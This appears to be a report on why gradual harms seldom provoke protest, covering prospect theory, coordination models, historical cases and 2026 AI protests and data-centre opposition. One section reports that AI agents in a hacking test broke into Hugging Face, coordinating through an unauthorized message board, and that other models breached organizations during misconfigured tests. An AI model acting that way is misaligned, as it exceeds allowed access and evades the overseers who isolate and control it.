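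*Differential Paths to Political Activism* (Cable, Walsh and Warland, 1988) compared activists from four community organizations that formed in response to the Three Mile Island accident, and found two paths into protest. Some people already held antinuclear views or knew others who did, while the accident itself drew in people with neither those views nor those contacts. *Emergence of interest groups on hazardous waste siting* (Williams and Payne, 1985) cites Walsh for the view that spare time and money also matter, and that groups form more easily when "an organized protest ideology is already available". The lack of comparable protest after some of the fuel melted in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966 supports the point about ideology, because America then had hardly any antinuclear movement. But the Fermi accident also led to no evacuation, which may also help explain the lack of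 protest.

By 1979, campaigners were ready to use an accident. In *Harrisburg*, Ralph Nader recalled that almost six years earlier he had spent nearly an hour urging the editor-in-chief of *Time* to run a cover story on nuclear power. The magazine did not run one until Three Mile Island. That September, about 200,000 people demonstrated in New York, according to Nuclear Heritage's *Three Mile Island accident*.

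Most residents who opposed restarting the station's undamaged reactor still gave the protest groups neither time nor money, Walsh and Rex Warland found in a 1983 article, *Social Movement Involvement in the Wake of a Nuclear Accident*. Voters in three nearby counties rejected the restart by about two to one in 1982, but the referendum was not binding and the reactor started again in 1985. The accident's national effects are also easy to exaggerate, because the industry was already in trouble. American utilities' orders had fallen from about 40 reactors in 1973 to two in 1978. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* credits the public with successfully demanding more regulation, but warns that one case is weak evidence.

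The Three Mile Island accident exposed people living nearby to less radiation, on average, than a chest X-ray does. Smoke from coal-fired power stations was almost certainly killing far more Americans every year, but governors had not advised people to evacuate because of it.

### When daily routines break down

Walsh's idea covers accidents well, but many protests begin without one. David Snow, Daniel Cress, Liam Downey and Andrew Jones proposed a broader account in *Disrupting the "Quotidian"*, which appeared in the journal Mobilization (1998). "Quotidian" means everyday, and they argued that people are most likely to act together when something disrupts, or threatens to disrupt, the routines they take for granted. They listed four kinds of disruption:

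- accidents that throw a community's routines into doubt or threaten its existence, as at Three Mile Island;
- intrusions on people's sense of privacy, safety and control, such as a plan for a waste dump near their homes;
- changes in how people get a living, when there is no longer enough work, food or shelter to go round;
- dramatic changes in social control, such as a collapse of order inside a prison.

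Their evidence came mainly from published studies of movements that had emerged, so it can't show how often people's routines broke down without protest. "Disruption" can also be applied as loosely as "opportunity".

Some of these disruptions are slow. Wages can fall behind prices for a decade, and Almeida considers the disruption of subsistence especially important in struggles over livelihoods. A slow change gives people time to adjust their routines little by little. A family whose well is going bad may boil the water one year and buy bottled water the next, so buying water is already routine by the time the well is useless.

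### Twenty small losses

A slow harm can escape opposition for three reasons. People's reference point may shift, as when a family whose water gradually worsens comes to judge it against last year's water. The cause may also stay uncertain, and no particular date prompts people to act. Some people expect a gradual loss of control to AI to go unopposed for the same reasons.

The value function from prospect theory can show what happens when the reference point moves. Under this function, someone who loses 100 all at once feels it as about −130. Suppose that protesting feels like −30 to him and is certain to restore whatever he counts as lost. He protests because the loss feels worse than protesting does.

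Now suppose he loses the same 100 in 20 steps of 5, and after each step fully accepts the new situation as normal. Each step feels like a loss of about 9, which is below the 30 at which he would protest, so he never does. Yet the felt losses add up to about 185, more than the pain of losing the 100 all at once. Each extra unit of a loss hurts a little less than the one before, but this effect starts over whenever he adopts a new reference point. Machiavelli advised rulers to inflict injuries all together, so that people would taste them less. In this example, following his advice would cause less total pain but provoke a revolt that the ruler could have avoided.

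Full adjustment is an extreme assumption. The next table shows what happens if the person moves his reference point only part of the way towards his new situation after each step.

| Adjustment after each step | Felt loss at step 20 if he has not acted | When he acts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | Step 4, after losing 20 |
| A quarter of the gap | 31 | Step 11, after losing 55 |
| Half of the gap | 17 | Never |
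| Full | 9 | Never |

Partial adjustment can therefore be enough to prevent protest, and slower adjustment can delay it until much of the loss has happened.

The example also assumes that he doesn't look ahead. If he knew at the first step that 19 more were coming, and that protesting now would stop them all, he would act immediately. It also assumes that a late protest can win back everything he still regards as lost. If protesting could reverse only the latest step, he would have no reason to act even with a perfect memory, because no single step is a big enough loss to justify protesting. A government that takes a little at a time can therefore avoid protest even if nobody's reference point moves. The example also leaves out the temptation to free ride, which makes protest harder in every row.

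### How soon does unusual weather seem normal?

In *Rapidly Declining Remarkability of Temperature Anomalies May Obscure Public Perception of Climate Change* (2019), Frances Moore and colleagues measured how quickly people's reference point for normal weather shifts. Using more than two billion Twitter posts written in the United States between 2014 and 2016, they compared how often people mentioned the weather with how unusual the local temperature was. People commented less on unusual temperatures if their area had recently had similar ones. Their sense of normal seemed to depend on the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier. With a reference point that shifts so quickly, even strong warming over a century might never seem very remarkable.

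But extreme temperatures put people in a worse mood, judging by the words they used, and this effect did not fade as the temperatures became familiar, even though people stopped remarking on them. In the worked example, by contrast, the felt loss shrinks as people adjust. If Moore and her colleagues are right, a slow harm may keep hurting as much while people say less about it. Twitter users aren't typical of the population, and a hot afternoon is a minor loss compared with an eviction, so the two-to-eight-year figure probably doesn't apply to other harms.

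Presenting the same trend differently can make it more noticeable. In *Binary Climate Data Visuals Amplify Perceived Impact of Climate Change*, Grace Liu and colleagues (2025) showed people data about a town that was getting warmer. Some saw its winter temperatures, which rose gradually. Others saw only whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. The second group rated the impact of climate change higher, at about 7.5 on a ten-point scale compared with 6.6. They also tended to see an abrupt change in the record, although the warming was gradual. People who have always skated on their town's lake have a similarly clear sign of warming when it stops freezing. But Liu and colleagues measured what people perceived, and the experiments on political messages suggest that greater concern often doesn't lead to action.

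### Knowing that other people are angry too

If people stop talking about a harm, they stop learning that their neighbours mind it, so it may go unopposed even if no individual has got used to it. *Grievance Shocks and Coordination in Collective Action*, by Correa, Nandong and Shadmehr, presents a model in which this happens when a harm worsens gradually.

In one model of protest, a citizen protests if her own grievance plus the share of other citizens she expects to protest is greater than 1. If her grievance is 0.7, for example, she protests if she expects more than 30% of the others to. She knows how aggrieved she is and how aggrieved people were on average in the previous period, but she can't observe how others feel now. When her own grievance has risen a little, she can't tell whether everyone's has risen or she has just had bad luck. When it has risen enormously, she can be fairly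 sure that something has happened to everybody, and she then expects about half of the population to be even angrier than she is.

Correa and her co-authors compare two ways the average grievance can rise from 0.3 to 0.7. If it rises in one jump, protesting is the only reasonable choice for most citizens. If it rises to 0.5 and later to 0.7, staying at home remains reasonable for most of them in both periods, because they can't rule out that others will stay at home too. Protesting would also be reasonable for these citizens, so a gradual rise doesn't guarantee quiet.

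The result holds only if people expect very large shared shocks to be rare, but much less rare than a normal distribution (a bell curve) would imply, and very large differences between individuals to be extremely rare. If people expect both to follow a normal distribution, the conclusion reverses. Fewer people are then certain to protest in the model after a larger shock, because a very aggrieved citizen concludes that she is unusual.

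Correa and colleagues looked for this pattern in Chile between 2014 and 2019. They measured grievance with a weekly poll of government approval and picked out the 15 weeks in which disapproval jumped most. After allowing for the level of disapproval, they found about 22 more protests a week in the three weeks after a jump than in the four weeks before. They found no such rise around other weeks. The difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.09), and they call the evidence suggestive. Some of the jumps also came while protests were already under way, so the protests may have caused the rise in disapproval.

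Two of the exceptions are Chile's large protests in 2016 and mid-2019, which strong unions organized without a jump in disapproval. A union can tell its members that others will turn out, and a shock can give people without a union the same expectation. This partly answers Tilly's objection that only highly mobilized groups respond quickly to a decline. In this model, a big enough shock lets scattered people respond quickly too, while a slow decline leaves them dependent on organizers.

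### Is it the refinery, the river or bad luck?

People may know that others are ill without knowing why. *The Social Production of Toxic Uncertainty* (2008), by Javier Auyero and Débora Swistun, draws on two and a half years of fieldwork in Flammable, a shantytown on the edge of Buenos Aires where Swistun had grown up. Its nearly 5,000 residents lived beside one of Argentina's largest petrochemical complexes, a river full of industrial waste, an incinerator and a landfill. In one study, half of the children had too much lead in their blood, compared with 17% in a poor neighbourhood elsewhere.

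Auyero and Swistun found doubt and confusion among residents, not the outrage an outsider might have expected. Some residents denied that the place was polluted, and others blamed the river or their neighbours' habits but not the companies. Auyero and Swistun give two reasons. First, contamination had built up slowly without interrupting work, schooling or family life, so residents judged the danger by how ordinary their lives felt. Second, powerful outsiders kept contradicting one another. Officials announced that they would move everyone and then forgot about it, doctors gave differing advice, and lawyers encouraged people to wait for compensation.

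This uncertainty makes the inequality p(G + D) > C harder to satisfy. A mother who isn't sure the refinery harmed her son has a lower estimate of D, the loss that protest could avert. If she doesn't know whom to confront, her estimate of p, the chance of success, also falls. The refinery also offered some jobs and paid for local projects, which she might lose by protesting. We can't tell from one neighbourhood how much each of these mattered, and poverty alone might have kept many residents quiet.

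Matthew Crenson's book *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) compares Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel towns in Indiana that both had filthy air. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary didn't pass one until 1962. Both cities had lived with this slow harm for decades, so its slowness can't explain why Gary acted later.

Crenson attributed Gary's delay to U.S. Steel, which had built the town and dominated its economy. The company didn't need to campaign against regulation because local politicians guessed what it would dislike and left the subject alone. Its managers also avoided taking a clear position that opponents could attack. East Chicago had several large employers, none as powerful as U.S. Steel. Crenson also surveyed leaders in 51 American cities and found that pollution was less likely to become a public issue where industry had a reputation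 for power.

People in both Gary and East Chicago needed steel jobs, but East Chicago acted 13 years earlier. This makes it less likely that Gary was slow to act simply because its people preferred jobs to clean air. The comparison is good evidence that local power can keep a slow harm off the agenda, but it doesn't show whether a sudden disaster would have overcome that power.

### Why not protest next year?

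Even when people know the cause of a slow harm, it rarely gives them a reason to act today rather than next month. Groups can put things off just as individuals do. *Collective Procrastination and Protest Cycles* (Gieczewski and Kocak, 2023) models protest by people who think about the future, and shows that having another chance to protest later can make people worse off.

The simplest version of the model has two citizens and two chances to protest. A protest succeeds only if both take part. Suppose that protesting lowers a citizen's payoff by 1, success raises each citizen's payoff by about 4, and a payoff a year away counts for 80% as much as the same payoff now. Each citizen has slightly different information about what success is worth, so neither can be certain what the other will do.

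If this is their last chance, a borderline citizen thinks the other citizen is equally likely to protest or stay home. Success must then be worth at least 2 to make protesting worthwhile. It is worth 4, so both protest and each gains a net 3. If they have a second chance next year, failing today differs less from waiting, because they can try again either way. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, which raises the value success must have today from 2 to 4.4. Success is worth only 4, so both wait. Each gets 2.4 instead of 3, so the second chance leaves them worse off.

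In a large population a selfish person would ignore these calculations, because his presence makes no real difference. Gieczewski and Kocak therefore assume that people care somewhat about their fellow citizens. In one of their examples, life under the existing regime is tolerable, but in any period there is a 2% chance that the government will introduce a bill that becomes law three periods later and makes everyone permanently worse off. If each citizen would lose more than 20 per period under the law, people start to protest in the last period before it takes effect. If the loss would be more than 80, they protest as soon as the bill appears. But they protest before there is any bill only if the loss would be above 1,800, more than twenty times the level that brings them out when a bill is announced.

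Gieczewski and Kocak apply their model to Hong Kong. Everyone there knew that the arrangement protecting its autonomy would formally expire in 2047, yet the large protests of 2003, 2014 and 2019 each responded to a particular bill or reform. Up to two million people marched in 2019, by which time the Chinese government had become much less willing to give way. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because the two chose places where people eventually protested. A simpler possible explanation is that opposition to a bill is easier to organize because a bill can be withdrawn.

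### Losses that governments spread out

Governments can reduce opposition to policies that impose losses by changing how those losses are felt. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), the political scientist Paul Pierson studied how Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher tried to cut welfare programmes. Politicians can claim credit for expanding a programme, but cutting one imposes definite losses on people who will notice them, in return for small and scattered gains to taxpayers. Politicians who make cuts therefore mainly try to avoid blame. Pierson says they can obscure a cut so that people don't see it or can't tell who made it, divide the people affected so that only some of them lose, or compensate those most likely to fight.

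The British state pension is an example of an obscured cut. In 1980 Thatcher's government stopped raising the basic pension in line with average earnings and linked it only to prices. The government saved little at first, but earnings usually grow faster than prices, and over about two decades the pension for a single person fell from roughly a quarter of average earnings to roughly a sixth. No pensioner received less than the year before, so those who compared the two payments saw no loss to protest.

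In 1990 the same government imposed a more sudden loss when it replaced a tax on property in England and Wales with the poll tax, a charge on nearly every adult that took little account of income. The bills stated a date and an amount, and everyone knew who had sent them. About 200,000 people demonstrated in London the day before the tax took effect, some of them rioted, and millions didn't pay. The government soon abandoned the tax. Pensioners are less likely than young adults to riot over anything, so the comparison isn't a clean test, but the form of the two losses probably made some difference.

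A loss imposed in steps can still be visible enough to provoke protest. In 1983 the United States Congress decided to raise the normal age for a state pension from 65 to 67. The change began with people born in 1938 and applied fully only to those born in 1960 or later, and few people protested. In 2023 France also decided to raise its pension age gradually, by three months for each year of birth, but more than a million people marched on a single day, by the police's count. French unions had made the final age, 64, the symbol of the reform. Costa Rica's electricity price rises of 1983 also came in steps, but residents still blocked roads. If a government publishes the timetable, people can add up the steps and protest against the total.

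Chance can also expose a hidden loss. Britain's formula for raising the state pension tracked prices, and inflation was so low in 1999 that a single pensioner got only 75 pence more a week the following April. Pensioners were furious, and the next year Tony Blair's government, which had kept the formula, gave them a rise of £5. The formula had been eroding pensions relative to wages for 20 years, but pensioners objected most loudly when it produced a rise so small that it seemed insulting.

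### Slow harms that people fought

The Swing riots spread across southern and eastern England from August 1830, after decades of slow change. Farm labourers had earned much of their winter income by threshing grain by hand, but farmers had been buying threshing machines since around 1800, and each machine took away some of that work. During the riots, labourers broke the machines, burned barns and demanded higher wages, often in the name of an imaginary leader called Captain Swing.

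In *Rage Against the Machines*, Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They identified parishes with machines from newspaper advertisements for farm sales and equipment, then compared them with records of about 3,000 incidents. Parishes with machines had more riots. Since farmers might have bought machines where labourers were already troublesome, Caprettini and Voth also used differences in soil. Heavy soils favoured wheat, which the early machines threshed best, so soil affected where farmers used machines but presumably had little direct effect on unrest. This method also indicated that machines caused unrest. The effect was weaker where labourers could find other work, and stronger where the enclosure of common land had already made them poorer.

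The study explains where people rioted better than it explains why they waited until 1830. Two bad harvests and a hard winter had just made things worse, so even this slow harm may have needed a sudden shock to provoke riots. But the machines also made this harm easier to protest than most slow ones, because a labourer could see what had replaced him and could stop it that night with a hammer. Someone who breathes slightly worse air each year has no such object to attack. The courts hanged 19 rioters and transported nearly 500 to Australia.

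People sometimes discover a slow harm all at once. Chemical waste had lain under the Love Canal district of Niagara Falls, New York, since the 1940s and 1950s. In August 1978 the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and advised pregnant women and children under two who lived nearest the dump to leave. Residents led by Lois Gibbs, who had never been an activist, campaigned for two years until the government agreed to move them. Sudden news of an old harm can provoke protest just as a sudden harm can, and such news may be the main difference between Love Canal and Flammable. But neither good information nor sudden danger guarantees protest. After Chernobyl, protest rose in some countries and not in others, a difference that Koopmans and Duyvendak attribute mainly to political opportunities.

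Climate change has produced some of the largest protests of this century, even though it is a gradual harm. Up to 400,000 people marched in New York in September 2014, and Almeida counts more than 2,000 other events around the world. The climate had not changed abruptly that week. Organizers chose the date because world leaders were meeting at the United Nations, which gave the marchers an audience and a deadline.

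Dates mattered even more in the school strikes. Greta Thunberg began sitting outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018, before a general election, and then continued every Friday. That October, the United Nations' climate panel reported that keeping warming to 1.5°C would require emissions to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. Campaigners turned this into "twelve years" to save the planet. The scientists had described a path for emissions, not a sudden catastrophe at the end of 2030, but a number of years is far easier to put on a placard. Organizers counted 7.6 million participants in a week of strikes in September 2019. That was still only about one person in a thousand worldwide, more than thirty years after scientists had begun to warn governments publicly.

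Other campaigners looked for a visible target. In 2011 police arrested more than 1,200 people outside the White House who were protesting against Keystone XL, a planned pipeline to carry oil from Canada. Unlike a gradual rise in global temperature, the pipeline had a route and an owner, and the president could refuse it permission, as he did in 2015. Many economists still thought it an odd target, because the State Department concluded after the protests that the pipeline alone was unlikely to change how much oil Canada extracted.

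Measures against climate change can create sudden losses too. By the government's count, nearly 290,000 people in yellow vests blocked roads across France in November 2018 over rising fuel prices and a further increase in fuel tax due the following January. Drivers could see the price at the pump and knew the government was adding to it, whereas the warming the tax was meant to limit would come over decades. Within three weeks the government dropped the increase.

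## Has AI provoked mass opposition so far?

By the end of November 2026, AI had not brought out crowds like those of the climate marches or the yellow vests. The largest street protests about AI itself drew a few hundred people. By comparison, more than three million people may have joined the "No Kings" protests against President Donald Trump's policies on one day in October 2025, according to an estimate by the sociologist Dana Fisher in Business Today's *No Kings* (2025). Peoples Dispatch's *7 million took to the streets across United States* (2025) gives a figure of seven million. Opposition to data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI, is much more widespread and has stopped many projects, but people can oppose a data centre for reasons that have little to do with AI.

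### Street protests

PauseAI, which campaigns to pause development of the most advanced AI, held its first London protest in 2023. Joseph Miller, who now directs the group's British branch, recalls in Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026) that he was one of two people who came. In May 2024 about 20 people protested in London as part of an action that PauseAI said covered 14 cities, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024).

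On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and a newer group called Pull the Plug led about 300 people past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer's report from the march, *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, describes it as the biggest AI protest the UK had seen. The marchers included illustrators who said AI was copying their work, people worried about the water that data centres use, and a computing graduate who feared human extinction. A dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon had dominated AI news that week, but the marchers the reporter asked about it hadn't been following it. The organizers had evidently reached some people who don't normally pay attention to AI policy.

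In San Francisco, Stop the AI Race wants the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if all the others credibly do the same. The group's leader, former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, counted nearly 200 people at its protest march in March. The group marched again on 11 July. Financial Express (2026) reports a crowd of about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* cites the San Francisco Chronicle's count of over 200.

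The September protests were smaller. Torrez reports in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) that about two dozen people gathered outside Dreamforce, a technology conference. Mediafax reports that dozens of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to City Hall on a Thursday, possibly the day of the Dreamforce rally, to ask the mayor to declare a local AI emergency. The marchers also called on employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit.

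On 20 October, activists held "Freeze AI Now" protests in about 50 American cities and college campuses. Climate activists and leaders from civil rights groups and labour unions had launched the organizer, Irreplaceable, in August, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Protesters everywhere demanded a freeze on AI development, but their complaints varied by place. In Colorado, students talked about cheating and the shrinking market for programmers, and an organizer called for a statewide moratorium, as Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reports. Students at Florida A&M, a historically Black university, were more concerned about surveillance and about software that rejects job applicants, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*.

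Stop the AI Race held marches in about 20 cities on 14 November, before a meeting between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The marchers wanted the two leaders to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence, AI that surpasses human mental abilities. The city count comes from the news agency AFP, in La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that PauseAI held another march in London that month.

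Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, and activists protested in New York and San Francisco. UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, citing the Guardian, reports that police detained several people in New York. In San Francisco, some signs read "Ban RSI", according to Africanews' *US* (2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Later that month, a man began a hunger strike over the same issue outside Anthropic's offices, and one other person joined him, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*.

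| Date in 2026 | Place | Reporters' count | Organizers' count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | About 300 at peak | 500 over the day | Transformer |
| March | San Francisco | — | Nearly 200 | Financial Express |
| 11 July | San Francisco | Over 200, or about 400 | — | Hindustan Times; Financial Express |
| 17 September | San Francisco | About 24 | — | Torrez |
| 20 October | San Francisco (one of about 50 places) | About 24 | — | KQED |
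| 14 November | San Francisco (one of about 20 cities) | About 150 | — | La Nación |
| 14 November | Paris | — | About 100 | La Nación |
| November | London | "Hundreds" | — | Yeni Şafak |
| 19 November | New York | About 30 | — | UA.News |
| 19 November | San Francisco | About 36 | — | UA.News |

The easiest protests to compare are the March, July and November marches, which the same group organized in San Francisco. Attendance did not clearly grow. Counting only San Francisco may understate later turnout, since by the autumn activists were protesting in many places on the same day. But if each of the 50 "Freeze AI Now" protests had been as large as the one outside OpenAI, the national total would still have been only about 1,200.

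### Before and after the break-in at Hugging Face

The summer of 2026 offers a rough test of whether an alarming AI incident leads people to protest. Between 11 and 13 July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

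In a further disclosure on 30 July, Anthropic said that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. That month Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone.

The San Francisco march of 11 July counts as "before". It took place on the first day of the attack, but the public didn't hear about the attack until five days later, so the marchers can't have been reacting to it.

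Crowds did not obviously grow after the disclosure. Before it, about 300 people marched in London and between 200 and 400 in San Francisco. Afterwards, the San Francisco march drew about 150. London's November march drew "hundreds", which is too vague to show whether it was larger than the one in February. Activists did protest in more places on one day, but PauseAI had already claimed protests in 14 cities in 2024.

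Group membership changed more. Foot reported in mid-September that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI's British campaign "in recent days", after stories about rogue agents and warnings of human extinction. Miller said the campaign had grown fairly steadily for three years until "suddenly last week it has all completely changed", and he credited much of the change to Coxon. If he is right, the surge came nearly two months after the Hugging Face disclosure, and an insider's warning may have prompted more people to join than the break-in itself, though the hacks may have made the warning easier to believe.

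Signing up for a campaign takes a minute, while going to a march may take most of a Saturday. If 20,000 people had signed up and 500 of them had come to the November march, one in 40 would have turned out. The same gap between concern and action appeared in the experiments with petitions and postcards.

The polls from before and after July can't be properly compared because they asked different questions. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June, only 14% of Americans said they would support a data centre for AI in their community, according to The Straits Times' *US data centre protests go national as backlash grows* (2026). In August, 75% told Heatmap Pro and Embold Research that they would oppose one near where they lived, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Opinion could have been the same in both months, since some people neither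 support nor oppose a data centre. Heatmap says Americans were roughly split a year earlier, so opposition probably rose, but much of the rise may have come before July.

Much of the new legislation concerned data centres and was already under way. State legislators filed more than 300 data centre bills in the first six weeks of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). New York's moratorium bill had passed by 17 June, when Engelfried's *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (2026) discussed it. On 14 July, two days before Hugging Face's disclosure, the state's governor ordered a one-year pause in environmental permits for the largest new data centres. Chicago's mayor ordered stricter reviews in August, as International Business Times' *AI Data Center Protests Spread Across 42 States* (2026) reports, but these also concerned data centres rather than hacking agents.

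Of the four measures, only membership clearly jumped after the incidents. This doesn't establish that the incidents caused the jump, because Coxon's resignation, tech layoffs and a presidential summit all came within a few months, and there is no comparable country where the news didn't reach people. The smaller autumn crowds don't show that the incidents put people off either, because the protests with only a few dozen people took place on weekdays, while the larger marches in London and San Francisco were at weekends.

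On 18 July, two days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, activists held 142 data-centre protests in 42 states. They had planned the protests in advance and were angry about power bills and water, not the break-in.

### A city council and a data centre

In February 2026 residents of New Brunswick, New Jersey, learned of a proposal for a data centre on a site where the city had planned a park. Less than two weeks later more than 300 people came to a council meeting in a room built for 80. The council voted unanimously to remove data centres from the site's permitted uses and restore the park, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). The meeting drew about as many people as the London march that month, though New Brunswick has about 55,000 residents and London has about nine million.

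Several organizations have tried to measure how much investment such opposition has stopped.

| Period in 2026 | Value of projects | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $130 billion (75 projects) | Blocked or delayed | Data Center Watch |
| April–June | $68 billion (45 projects) | Blocked or delayed | Data Center Watch, via Bloomberg and Tom's Hardware |
| July–September | About $130 billion | Cancelled | Heatmap, via Random Lengths News |
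| July–September | $64 billion | Halted | Planetizen |

The second-quarter figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026), and the lower third-quarter estimate comes from McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026), published by the planning website Planetizen. The table doesn't show a single trend, because the trackers count different things. Heatmap counts cancellations, and found at least $260 billion worth by the end of September. About half of that came in the third quarter, which leaves roughly $130 billion for the first half of the year. Data Center Watch's total for those six months is $198 billion, which would be expected to be higher because it includes delays. The two third-quarter estimates are harder to reconcile.

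All these sums are rough. Only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, so Heatmap considers its total an undercount. But some cancelled projects might have failed anyway for lack of money or electricity. Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met local backlash this year were cancelled, but we would need to compare them with similar projects that met no backlash to know how many the opponents stopped. The industry is still building quickly. Heatmap expects the largest technology companies to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI this year.

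The opposition has also become more organized. Data Center Watch counted 396 active groups at the end of 2025 and 833 across 49 states by March 2026. It counted 843 in its next report, so most of the growth happened in one winter. Estimates of local bans and moratoriums range from more than 69 as of midyear (International Business Times) to more than 300 (Jefferson Public Radio).

### Who opposes data centres, and why?

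Residents who oppose data centres mainly complain about higher electricity bills, water use, noise and pollution. Some also object to secrecy; in some places, officials had signed non-disclosure agreements with developers before residents knew about a project. Opponents have some reason to worry about prices. Wholesale power prices on PJM, the largest electricity grid in the United States, rose 76% in the year to early 2026, according to International Business Times. However, household bills don't rise at the same rate, and data centres were not the only cause.

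The protests of 18 July brought together people who disagree about much else. Amy Kremer, a co-founder of the organizer, Humans First, once helped lead the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Texas had the most rallies. In California's Imperial County, a left-leaning activist who helped lead a protest was concerned about a project that could take 260 million gallons of water a year from the Colorado River. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium, and a House committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill to make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades.

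Some critics question whether the movement is as spontaneous as it looks. Energy-industry commentators say that national environmental funders have paid for groups that appear local, and a developer in Utah claimed that opponents had been bused in from elsewhere. Outside support wouldn't be unusual, since many of the movements in earlier sections had help from churches, unions or foreign campaigners. But it doesn't easily explain a crowd in New Brunswick that was nearly four times the room's capacity, or a poll in which three quarters of Americans were opposed.

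### Does a visible local project fit the theory better than a distant danger?

A proposed data centre meets most of the conditions that help people organize against a threat. It has an address and an owner, and residents often hear of it suddenly. A council can usually refuse permission, and the neighbours may already know one another. The loss D is tiny compared with human extinction, but the chance of success p is far higher. One more person in a council chamber also matters more than one more person outside OpenAI, because councillors need residents' votes and OpenAI's managers don't need votes from protesters.

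The threat account therefore explains the difference well, but opportunity probably played a part too. Data Center Watch says communities now have an "opposition playbook", and each victory gives people elsewhere reason to think they might win. We also can't tell from this comparison which feature matters most, because a data centre is more visible than extinction risk, closer to home and easier to stop. These features can occur separately, since people who live near an AI company's headquarters can see the building but can't vote it down.

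A more serious objection is that many of these people may not be opposing AI. Critics call them NIMBYs ("not in my back yard"), people who object to a development only because it is near them. A bottling plant that used as much water might have met the same resistance. Kremer and some other organizers of the July protests opposed moratoriums like New York's. They wanted more openness, protection for local water and health, and well-paid union jobs, and a company could grant all of that and still train a more powerful model. But marchers in London and students in Colorado brought up data centres alongside their other complaints about AI, so the two causes overlap for some people.

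Students in New Haven, Connecticut, walked out of class over a local use of AI that had nothing to do with land or water. In November an arts school used AI to make a poster celebrating one of its students, who was upset to appear in it. He and another student planned a petition and then a walkout, and nearly 200 students left class, according to WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026). That is about as many people as Trazzi counted at his march in March, all from a single school. The principal said the school would mark them absent.

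The students who walked out over the AI poster had someone to blame, someone with the power to stop its use, and classmates who would notice if they stayed behind. The poster also gave them an occasion to act on broader fears, including companies copying their writing and AI's effect on the environment. We can't tell from one walkout how common such protests are, since reporters rarely visit schools where an AI poster draws no objection.

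Local governments may soon reduce the number of such occasions involving data centres. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes officials who restrict data centres before any developer has proposed one. These restrictions are a victory for opponents but could also leave them with less to organize against, as happened when the Dutch and Swiss governments postponed their nuclear projects.

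### Unions and open letters

The largest collective actions over AI so far were probably two Hollywood strikes in 2023. About 11,500 writers struck for 148 days, and a much larger union of actors struck for nearly four months. AI was one issue among several, and pay was at least as important, so not everyone on the picket lines can be counted as a protester against AI. But both unions won limits on how studios could use it. They had members, strike rules and an expiring contract before most people had heard of ChatGPT, and they faced employers who could give them what they wanted. Unions also partly deter free riding, because a non-striker risks more disapproval than someone who skips a march.

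Unions have played a smaller part in the protests of 2026. The president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association called for "educators, not ed-tech" at the Boston protest on 20 October, according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). Pull the Plug has called another London march for 5 December, and its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* page lets people choose to walk with a trade union bloc. A union leader's speech or a place in a march commits members to much less than a strike does.

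Signing an open letter takes even less effort. A March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems collected more than 30,000 signatures. In July 2026, AI employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Such a letter can be influential with few signatures, because employees who publicly criticize the industry may risk their careers and may know things the public doesn't. This also makes it poor evidence of mass opposition. It is also hard to use in a before-and-after comparison, because it appeared in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in.

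### Worry, priority and willingness to act

Many Americans were worried about AI well before the incidents of 2026. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development* reports a more recent survey, cited by France 24, in which 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to job losses, but it doesn't name the pollster. People who expect job losses may not expect to lose their own jobs, and in Einwohner and Maher's terms, a threat has to seem applicable as well as severe.

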